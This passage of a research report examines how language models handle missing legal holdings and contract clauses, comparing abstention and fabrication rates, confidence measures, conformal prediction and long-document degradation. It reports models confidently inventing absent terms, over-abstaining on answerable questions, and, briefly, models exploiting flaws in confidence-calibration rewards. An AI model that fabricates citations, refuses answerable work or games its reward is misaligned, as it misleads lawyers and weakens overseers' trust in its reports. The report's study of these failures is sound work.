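Demir's October 2026 test of missing legal authority measures the same tendency. In some questions, the right holding was replaced with the most similarly worded holding available from another case, making "none of these" the correct choice. The replacements resembled the original holdings about as closely as the dataset's existing wrong options did.

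In one question, the court had declined to introduce a remedy that looked better for the appellant in hindsight. After the replacement, the right answer was "none of these", but all six general-purpose models chose an option about a remedy that a party had not pursued in time.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of generating text. One of these models, Jev, was trained to give probabilities that match how often each outcome occurs.

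| Model | Correct when the right holding was always listed | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
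| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |

How well a model chooses the right holding does not determine how readily it abstains. GLM 5.3 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were almost equally accurate when the right holding was always available, but when it was missing, Haiku chose a wrong holding much more often. Demir attributes the general-purpose models' errors to training and grading that reward giving an answer, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

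Jev appears the safest on questions without a right holding, but it also chose "none" on many questions that had one. The published rates imply that it made this mistake about 800 more times than Gemini, while picking only about 30 fewer wrong holdings over the whole test. Its lower accuracy on questions with a right holding canceled most of its advantage on those without one.

Demir got a better trade-off between wrong citations and unnecessary referrals to a person by accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. On the 3,720 questions compared, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary referrals rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one more unnecessary check for each wrong citation avoided. A lawyer would probably accept this, since a wrong citation can end up in a court filing.

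One of Demir's other results suggests that a model's tendency to answer depends on the questions used to train it. Before additional training, Qwen3 8B wrongly chose "none" for 58.1% of the questions that had a right holding, and it picked a holding for 21.8% of the questions that had no right one. After Demir trained it on 10,000 labeled questions, some with the right holding missing, the first rate fell to 7.2% but the second rose to 38.1%.

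The test covers one way that information can be missing, uses short passages, and always includes "none of these" among the options. Users' questions about contracts usually offer no such option, so models may abstain even less often when answering them.

### When models abstain too much

The line about "I abstain" in Moon's experiment eliminated most of the models' correct answers. A model that abstains on 91 of 100 questions can get at most 9 right, whereas Moon's models got between 35% and 61% right when they had to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a milder effect on 50 questions. An instruction to abstain without sufficient evidence stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from hallucinating, but both models also abstained on 10% of the answerable questions.

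In contract review, a reader can mistake a model's excessive caution for a finding. The wrong "no related clause" answers in ContractEval may partly reflect low confidence, but a reader would take them to mean that the clause is absent. An answer such as "I did not find a clause, but I am not certain" would prompt the reader to check.

Whether newer models abstain more depends on the developer. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen people, businesses, paintings and other subjects. An automated check, which agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, classified each reply as an abstention, a hallucination, or a match with a reference description. The published rates imply the following shares of all replies.

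| Model | Abstained | Hallucinated about the subject | Matched the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 7.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 3.9% | 46.5% |
| Grok 3 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 77.6% |
| Grok 4 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 13.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 6.6% | 44.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models abstained far more and hallucinated less than the previous generation. But both the full-size and mini versions gave nearly two fewer matching replies for every hallucination avoided. Grok 4 hallucinated less than Grok 3 while abstaining about as often, so its improvement came from better answers rather than more abstentions.

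A model can abstain more often without giving fewer useful answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama abstained on 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. Llama mostly abstained on questions that a model of its ability would have got wrong. All these questions tested recall, and a model may behave differently when it is given a contract to read.

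The increase in abstention among OpenAI's models may not have lasted. Live in the Future, a secondary source, reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded up to then, 57%, on a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. But when the model did not know the answer, it answered wrongly nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. Demir's results from October 2026 also show no general move toward caution among cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 picked a wrong holding almost as often as GPT-4o mini, which is more than two years old.

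## Whether a model's confidence can be measured and trusted

Even when a model's answer expresses no doubt, software can estimate how likely it is to be right, for example by checking whether the model gives the same answer twice. A reviewer could then check the answers with the lowest estimates first. This helps only if the estimate is low for wrong answers like "Delaware law, Section 14.2", and the evidence on that is not encouraging.

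### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about contracts, states 95% confidence each time, and gets 80 right. The usual measure of such a gap is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Here all 100 answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15.

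The risk-coverage curve measures how well confidence helps a reviewer find the 20 wrong answers, which the ECE does not identify. Coverage is the share of answers the reviewer accepts without checking, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong.

| Coverage | Risk when every answer has 95% confidence | Risk if confidence ranked the answers perfectly |
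|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of ranking ability. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

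A model can have either property without the other. If the model in the example stated 80% confidence in every answer, its ECE would drop to zero, but the reviewer still couldn't use the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it stated 95% for every right answer and 94% for every wrong one, its ECE would still be about 0.15, but the reviewer could catch every error by setting a cutoff between the two scores.

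### Six ways to estimate confidence

The simplest estimate of a model's confidence uses **token probabilities**. Software multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer, or averages their logarithms so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. The result measures how likely the wording was, so if the model splits its probability between two phrasings with the same meaning, such as "Delaware law" and "the laws of the State of Delaware", both look doubtful. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) reports that this kind of estimate had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 26% for Qwen3 8B on seven general language tasks.

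Probabilities are easier to use when the model chooses from a list, because they aren't split among different wordings of the same answer. In Demir's test of missing legal holdings, the decision models' probability for "none of these" distinguished questions that had a correct holding from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. The model with the best AUROC, pplx-decider, recognized only 43.5% of the questions that had no correct holding. Its probabilities contained information that its choices didn't use, since a lower threshold for answering "none" raised this share to 57.7%, while raising its rate of wrongly answering "none" from 1.8% to 4.2%.

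A system can also ask the model for its confidence as a **stated percentage**, which the model generates like any other text. Demir tried this with GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 questions. When the right holding was missing, the model picked a wrong one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 90% still removed many of the wrong picks, so the percentages helped rank the answers, but Demir notes that finding such a cutoff requires labeled data.

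A third method is **self-checking**. The software prompts the model again with the question, its answer, and a request to say whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

The fourth, **agreement among repeated samples**, doesn't require access to probabilities. The system asks the model the same question several times with random sampling and counts how often the answers match. On ContractNLI, the dataset of non-disclosure agreements, Jawad and Caragea found an ECE of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B with 15 samples, compared with 30% for stated percentages.

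**Semantic entropy** refines this by comparing meanings instead of wordings. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, the system draws K answers and uses a language-inference model to put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. If p_k is the share of answers in cluster k, then

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Suppose six of ten answers name Delaware in various wordings, three name New York, and one reports no choice of law. With natural logarithms, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90, and dividing by the maximum, ln 10, gives 0.39. If all ten name Delaware, H is zero, which is supposed to indicate a reliable answer.

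Results for semantic entropy vary widely. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for a simpler measure of sample agreement, although the paper promotes a rival detector, which scored 0.825.

The last method is a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Researchers mark a set of answers right or wrong, record the activations at the last token, and train the classifier on this data. This requires access to the activations, which users of commercial services don't have.

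*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these methods on trivia and science questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across models and question sets.

| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
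|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-checking | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. Its poor result on repeated errors is almost true by definition, since an error that every sample repeats has an entropy of about zero. The other methods also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative because nothing in their design makes that inevitable. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so a larger share of their errors were the kind that sampling can't detect.

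For the second probe, another model reads the first model's answer, and the system combines scores from both sets of activations. This helped in every comparison of repeated errors, but the questions tested recall without a document to read.

The closest test of these methods on contract questions is Dang's (2025) thesis, *Detecting and Understanding Hallucinations in Legal Language Models*. Dang built a detector from semantic entropy, attention patterns and internal activations, and withheld the contract to make a model invent answers to CUAD questions. The thesis provides no usable figures, because its list of tables labels some results "hypothetical" and some data "fabricated".

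### Correcting confidence with distractions

Jawad and Caragea's method tests whether a model keeps its answer when given misleading hints. It adds a false claim to the prompt, such as that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and records whether the model's answer or confidence changes. It then scales down the original confidence for unstable answers, using a formula fitted to labeled examples. On ContractNLI, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 30% to about 4%.

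That is a large improvement in calibration, but it may not help much with ranking. Jawad and Caragea also report that the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), fell from 31.0% to 22.6%. A system that was right 65% of the time and gave every answer 65% confidence would score almost the same (0.65 × 0.35 = 22.8%), though its confidence wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. They don't report accuracy on ContractNLI, so it's unclear how much the method improves ranking there. On four other datasets, it raised Qwen3 8B's AUROC from 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78. Sample agreement scored 0.51–0.53 on the same four, barely better than chance.

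### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to give better probabilities, but a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not achieve this. *SanSi* (2026) explains that a model maximizes its expected reward under this scheme by putting all its probability on one option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that training with this reward will produce overconfident models.

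The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Unlike the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers, it needs no confidence threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method that combines correctness with the Brier score. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

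R = c − (q − c)².

For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²,

which is highest at q = p. In the example with 100 answers, p is 0.80. Stating 95% earns an average of 0.6175 per answer, and stating 80% earns 0.64. Because p² grows with p, the model also still benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

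*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty, which is also proper, has no upper limit and can reward deliberate errors. If the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence would earn an average of 0.3 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.61, or −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. With the Brier penalty, the best answer would average 0.09 and the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit flaws in some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

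Training with a scoring-rule reward may improve calibration only slightly more than ordinary training on labeled answers. In three training runs for "SanSi", a scoring-rule reward gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.064 to 0.093, while supervised training gave 0.079 to 0.100, with similar accuracy. Supervised training alone can help a great deal when a model starts out badly calibrated. Training on Demir's 10,000 labeled questions lowered Qwen3 8B's ECE from 0.504 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC for detecting a missing holding from 0.66 to 0.89. Training on probabilities from the decision model Jev, with no labels, gave nearly the same ECE, 0.025.

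Even so, the version trained on labels often picked a holding when none was right. ECE is an average over all the questions, so a model can have a low ECE and still often invent answers. The test questions also came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the calibration might not carry over to contracts. Demir cites an audit in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when its input contained no information relevant to the answer, which is similar to asking about a clause that is missing from a contract.

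### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. For the question of governing law, a system could apply the standard version, split-conformal prediction, as follows:

1. Collect m contracts and label the right answer for each, including "no clause" where there is none.
2. Run the model on each contract and record a score of 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
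3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, and take as the threshold the k-th smallest score, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new contract, report every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 labeled contracts and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns 60% to Delaware, 25% to "no clause" and 10% to New York for the supply agreement, the set contains Delaware and "no clause", so the reviewer knows to check the contract.

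The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but it requires the new contract to be exchangeable with the labeled ones, meaning that if they were all shuffled together, nothing would reveal which one was new. In practice, the new contract should come from the same mix of documents. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common" and warns that they can make the sets misleading. A firm that calibrated a system on public CUAD contracts and used it on private supply agreements would not have the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines how the guarantee can also be lost by changing the model's configuration after calibration.

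Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all contracts, so it can hide frequent errors on absent terms. In CUAD's test split, 81% of contracts have a governing-law clause. If a system's sets always included the right law for those contracts but left out "no clause" for half of the others, they would still include the right answer about 91% of the time. The system would meet a 90% guarantee despite failing on half of the contracts without a clause, where a reviewer most needs a warning.

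One solution is to set a separate threshold for "no clause" using only contracts that lack the clause, but these are scarce. The 19 in CUAD's test split are just enough for a 95% guarantee, because k is then 19 and the threshold is the worst score observed. With a threshold that lenient, the set might include "no clause" for nearly every contract, which would be safe but not very helpful. A 99% guarantee would take at least 99 such contracts.

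### When every answer names the same absent clause

All methods that measure confidence by how often sampled answers agree assume that a model's guesses vary. If a model invents a choice-of-law clause because similar contracts usually have one, the same tendency affects every sample, and the answers may all match.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test on contracts. They took one statement for each of 93 ContractNLI agreements and asked each of four models twelve times whether the agreement entailed it, contradicted it or did not mention it. They varied whether the prompt included the dataset's other 16 statements and which labels they asked for. When a model gave the same answer all twelve times, that answer was right 80% of the time for Jev, 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 89% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 92% for Claude Sonnet 5.

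The published counts also show how much the meaning of agreement depends on the answer.

| Model | Right when all twelve answers were "entailed" or all were "contradicted" | Right when all twelve answers were "not mentioned" |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 43 of 60 (72%) | 24 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40 of 51 (78%) | 26 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41 of 48 (85%) | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38 of 43 (88%) | 32 of 33 |

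A unanimous "not mentioned" was almost always right, but a unanimous claim that the agreement settled the point was wrong about one time in five. In 28 of those 40 wrong cases, the annotators had found that the agreement did not mention the point. These numbers are small and come from the same 93 agreements, but they show that a model can claim twelve times out of twelve that an agreement settles a point the agreement does not mention.

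Sending the same request twelve times was even less informative. In a separate test on 30 agreements, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time for each one, including the 5 it got wrong. Taking the majority of three answers on the 93 agreements changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, with no clear gain for any model.

Zhang and colleagues did not test why the errors repeated. The three general-purpose models mostly erred by answering "entailed" (13 of their 15 repeated errors about unmentioned points), as expected if they relied on the usual terms of such agreements. But Jev more often answered "contradicted". One agreement limited how the recipient could use confidential information but, according to the annotators, did not address whether the recipient gained any rights. Jev answered twelve times that this agreement contradicted the statement that it granted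 no rights. Non-disclosure agreements often say that they grant no rights, so a guess based on boilerplate would probably have been "entailed". Jev's error looks more like a misreading of a nearby clause.

Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again, but how much more is disputed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement on wrong answers, and more accurate models agreed more often.

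Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. But their questions were open-ended, whereas multiple-choice questions give every model the same tempting wrong options. A contract can do this too, for example when it has "Delaware" on its first page and "New York" in its arbitration clause. Demir's results fall in between. When Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding, pplx-decider chose the same one about half the time, so requiring the two to agree halved the wrong citations.

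No published test appears to have measured how often several models name the same absent clause in a contract. The inference that they would do so is based on these results and on the similar errors Arbel and Hoffman found when models predicted hidden clauses.

Ignoring shared errors can make agreement between models seem much more reliable than it is, especially for rare terms. For example, 3 of CUAD's 102 test contracts contain a most-favored-nation clause. Suppose three models always find a real one and each invent one in 10% of the other contracts. If their errors were independent, all three would report an absent clause in only 0.1% of those contracts, and about 3% of their unanimous reports of a clause would be false. If they always made the same errors, about 77% would be false. Real models are somewhere between these extremes, and a reviewer can't tell where from three matching answers.

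## How answers get worse as the document gets longer

Many tests of contract review, including ContractNLI, use documents much shorter than the 51,000-token supply agreement. Real contracts can be even longer. The 170 credit agreements in *KG-QAGen* (2025), all filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, average about 84,000 tokens, and the longest has 233,000.

Models answer less accurately as their input grows, and most also make up more facts. The causes are hard to separate because a longer document usually has more look-alike passages, more places to search and more cross-references.

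### Fabrication at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) provides the most extensive measurements. It covers 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (roughly 50, 200 and 310 pages).

Roig used a program to fill a database with invented entities and facts about them, then generated documents from the database using templates. Because the database records everything the documents contain, a program could score the answers without human annotators or a language model as judge. This avoids the problem of overlooked clauses in CUAD, whose builders annotated real contracts.

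Some of Roig's questions have no answer in the documents. They are about either an entity that appears nowhere or an optional field that a particular document leaves out. A question about a missing field is very similar to a question about a term that a contract doesn't contain. But the published fabrication rate combines both kinds of question, so the rate for missing fields alone is unknown.

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. The table gives selected best-case rates, meaning the lowest rate a model achieved at any temperature on any hardware.

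| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
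| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67% | 53.89% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated an answer to about one unanswerable question in four. Of the 26 models that Roig also tested at 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated answers more often than at 32,000 and 7 did so less often, with a median change of +3.8 percentage points. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the rate rose for 9 of 11 models, with a median change of +6.0 points.

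Roig discusses only three of the seven models that improved at 128,000 tokens, and notes that all three performed poorly overall and got worse at questions that had answers. That doesn't explain the improvement in GLM 4.7, which was one of the more accurate models at 128,000 tokens. Its rate fell from 16% to 10%, then rose to 47% at 200,000.

No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but this is weaker evidence of a general limit than it sounds. Only 11 models were tested at that length. Roig left out models that did not natively support the longer input, which excluded the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5. Qwen3 Next exceeded 10% by a quarter of a percentage point.

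GLM 4.5's fabrication rate nearly tripled, from 1.19% to 3.19%, but this increase also rests on few errors. The published percentages are consistent with 126 unanswerable questions per run at 32,000 tokens and 180 at 128,000. If those counts are right, GLM 4.5 fabricated about 1.5 answers per run at the shorter length and about 6 at the longer one. A few questions that were unusually likely to draw fabricated answers could account for the difference. The evidence that length increases fabrication is stronger across the whole group of models than for GLM 4.5 alone.

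Users will probably see higher rates than these, because picking the lowest of several noisy results underestimates the true rate. Qwen3 235B, for example, fabricated 21.6% of the time on one server and 24.0% on another with the same hardware and settings.

A model's ability to find facts was a poor guide to how often it fabricated answers. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. A buyer who tested only whether the models could find existing clauses would have rated them about the same.

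Temperature had little effect on fabrication. In 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, a setting above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate, usually by a small margin. But at long lengths, some models at temperature zero got stuck repeating text and never finished. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at 128,000 tokens, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and also developed the test method. Nobody has independently replicated the results, which include no proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The longer inputs contain more documents generated from templates, not one longer document. Length and the number of similar passages rose together, so it is unclear from the study which of them caused the extra fabrication.

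### How attention spreads over a longer text

Part of the explanation may be the way attention distributes weight. An attention head calculates its weights from a score, s, for each earlier token, and the weights always add up to 1:

w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Since the weights have a fixed total, every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose, as an illustration, that one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of N irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then

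w = e^10 / (e^10 + N).

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 73% |
| 51,000 (the supply agreement) | 30% |
| 128,000 | 15% |
| 200,000 | 10% |

These scores are invented, and a real model combines many heads over many layers. A head can also compensate for dilution by widening the gap between scores. Raising the advantage from 10 to 13.2 would keep the weight at 73% among 200,000 tokens, and training on long texts might teach a model to do this. Dilution therefore makes a long document harder to use but doesn't set a fixed limit.

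The same formula suggests why distractors do more damage than ordinary text. A token that scores 9 points above the irrelevant ones, and one point below the relevant token, takes as much weight as e^9, or about 8,100, irrelevant tokens, which is nearly 13 pages of text. Adding five such tokens to the 8,000 in the table would lower the relevant token's weight from 73% to 31%, about the same effect as lengthening the text to 51,000 tokens.

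Contracts contain many such passages. A master agreement and its order forms may have nearly identical liability clauses, each with a different cap. A model could then misattribute a cap by reporting it from the wrong document. The long-document tests described here used other kinds of distractor, so how often this happens is an open question.

### Short answers in long texts

A choice-of-law clause is usually a sentence or two. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have more trouble finding short passages than long ones. They used questions from biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics, and prepared short, medium and long versions of the passage with the answer, each sufficient to answer the question. They then placed each version among roughly 20,000 tokens of distractors, which were on related topics in the biomedical and general-knowledge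 tests.

Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 48% of the biomedical questions correctly with the short passage, 62% with the medium one and 73% with the long one. GPT-4o rose from 77% with the short passage to 98% with the long one, and Llama 3.1 405B from 74% to 92%. Without the distractors, all three scored at least 96% even with the short passage, so it contained enough information to answer nearly all the questions.

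Longer passages might be easier to find because they repeat the answer, not because they are longer. In an example from the biomedical set, the long version includes database rows that repeat the answer, so a model that overlooks one statement of it can still find another. A contract normally states its choice of law only once, so the results for short passages are probably the better guide.

If a clause fills 0.25% of the supply agreement, the average for CUAD's contracts, it has about 130 tokens out of 51,000.

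### Position

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported the best-known finding on long inputs, that models used information at the beginning or end better than information in the middle. The models in that study are now several generations old.

Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% of the questions correctly when the short biomedical passage was at the start of the input, but only 33% when it was near the end. With the long passage, accuracy fell less, from 84% to 65%. The other models also did worse when short passages came later, and the effect was smaller for general knowledge than for biomedicine and mathematics.

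The two results conflict on whether the end of the input is a good or bad place for relevant text, so neither is a dependable rule for contracts. A clause's position in the agreement can also be a misleading guide to its position in the input. If 100 pages of annexes follow the main agreement, a choice-of-law clause near the end of that agreement is in the middle of the input.

A clause's position can directly explain why a model omits it, because the model may overlook clauses in some parts of a document. A clause that doesn't exist has no position, so position can only indirectly lead a model to invent one, for example if the model gives more weight to "a Delaware corporation" on the first page than to the text that follows.

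### Evidence in several places

As the input gets longer, models lose more accuracy on questions that require combining passages than on questions a single passage can answer. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) put unrelated passages in front of a 256-token passage containing the answer until the input reached 2,048 tokens. They used 200 questions from SQuAD, where one passage is enough, and 200 from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several.

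| Model and question set | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5% | 26.0% |

Dhara and Sheth explain the difference with a simple model in which a passage receives attention only in proportion to its share of the text. A 256-token passage in a 2,048-token text would get one-eighth of the attention. A question that requires k successful steps would then have a success rate proportional to (1/8)^k, so accuracy would drop much more when k is 2 than when it is 1. The results follow this pattern, but the model overstates the size of the drop. GPT-4.1 lost only a tenth of its accuracy on SQuAD, not seven-eighths, so relevant text clearly gets more than its proportional share of attention.

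The experiment is also flawed for HotpotQA in particular, because a single 256-token window may not contain all the passages a question needs. The models may therefore have been guessing part of the answer even at the shortest length, and some of the drop could come from extra text making those guesses worse. The longest input was also only about three pages.

Roig found a similar decline at much greater lengths. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered about 93% of questions correctly, whether they concerned one document or several. At 200,000 tokens, it correctly answered 82% of the single-document questions and 61% of those that required combining documents.

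In a contract, this weakness would tend to produce distorted answers, because an exception can be pages away from its rule. A model that finds the liability cap in Section 9 but misses the fraud exception in Section 17 misstates a real clause.

*KG-QAGen* shows how quickly performance can fall on real credit agreements of this length. Annotators marked the people, organizations, roles and addresses in each agreement and the links between them. A program then turned these links into 20,139 questions of varying complexity. An easy question is what position a named person holds, while a hard one is who holds one position but not another at the company associated with a certain address.

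The test covered 13 models from 2025 or earlier. They replied "not found" to 15% of the easiest questions and 77% of the most complex. Every question came from a link that the annotators had marked, so each "not found" was an omission unless the annotators had made a mistake. GPT-4o's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answer and the right one, fell from 0.53 on easy questions to 0.12 on hard ones.

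These figures measure the effect of complexity, not length. The researchers also sent the questions in batches of 50, which may have made every question harder. The test has no questions about terms that are absent from an agreement, so a model would lose no points for inventing a guarantor for every agreement without one.

Even so, 15% is a high omission rate for facts as simple as a person's job title.

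### Length without distraction

A longer input can lower accuracy even when a model finds everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the beginning of the input and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they had the model recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted any wrong character as a failure.

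The four tasks were adding up three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming. The table shows some results for two small open models.

| Model and task | Accuracy without essays | Accuracy at 30,000 tokens | Exact recitation, without essays and at 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding variables | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100%, 83% |
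| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97%, 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99%, 89% |
| Mistral 7B, adding variables | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100%, 99% |

Du and colleagues report accuracy losses of 13.9 to 85 percentage points, with both ends of the range coming from the small open models. Llama's loss on mathematics at 30,000 tokens was slightly below that range, at 12.3 points. In the case with the 85-point loss, exact recitation also fell by 17 points, so retrieval was imperfect too. The clearest evidence that accuracy can fall even when retrieval works is Mistral's 66-point loss in adding variables, because it could still recite the facts 99% of the time.

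The researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces to reduce distraction. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points when adding variables and 20 when answering multiple-choice questions. Moving the facts next to the question, with the blank space before them, reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by 7.9 to 50 points, depending on the model and task. Attention dilution can't explain this, because masked tokens receive no weight. Only the distance between the facts and the question had increased. The researchers connect the drop to earlier research that attributes such losses to training, in which models rarely learn to relate text this far apart.

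Larger commercial models declined much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, 3.1 in programming, 1 on multiple-choice questions and none in adding variables. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics.

Claude's results look unreliable. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Worse reasoning alone would not normally push a score below chance, so Claude may have answered in a format that the scoring rejected. Its published results for adding variables and for programming are also identical, which may be a copying error.

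Length alone can greatly harm a small model's performance, but there is little evidence that it does the same to a strong model. None of the four tasks involved a missing fact, so the experiment can't show whether length alone leads models to invent facts.

### Reciting the evidence first

If a longer input makes answers worse even when the model can find the evidence, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant passages word for word, then giving it only those passages and the question in a new prompt.

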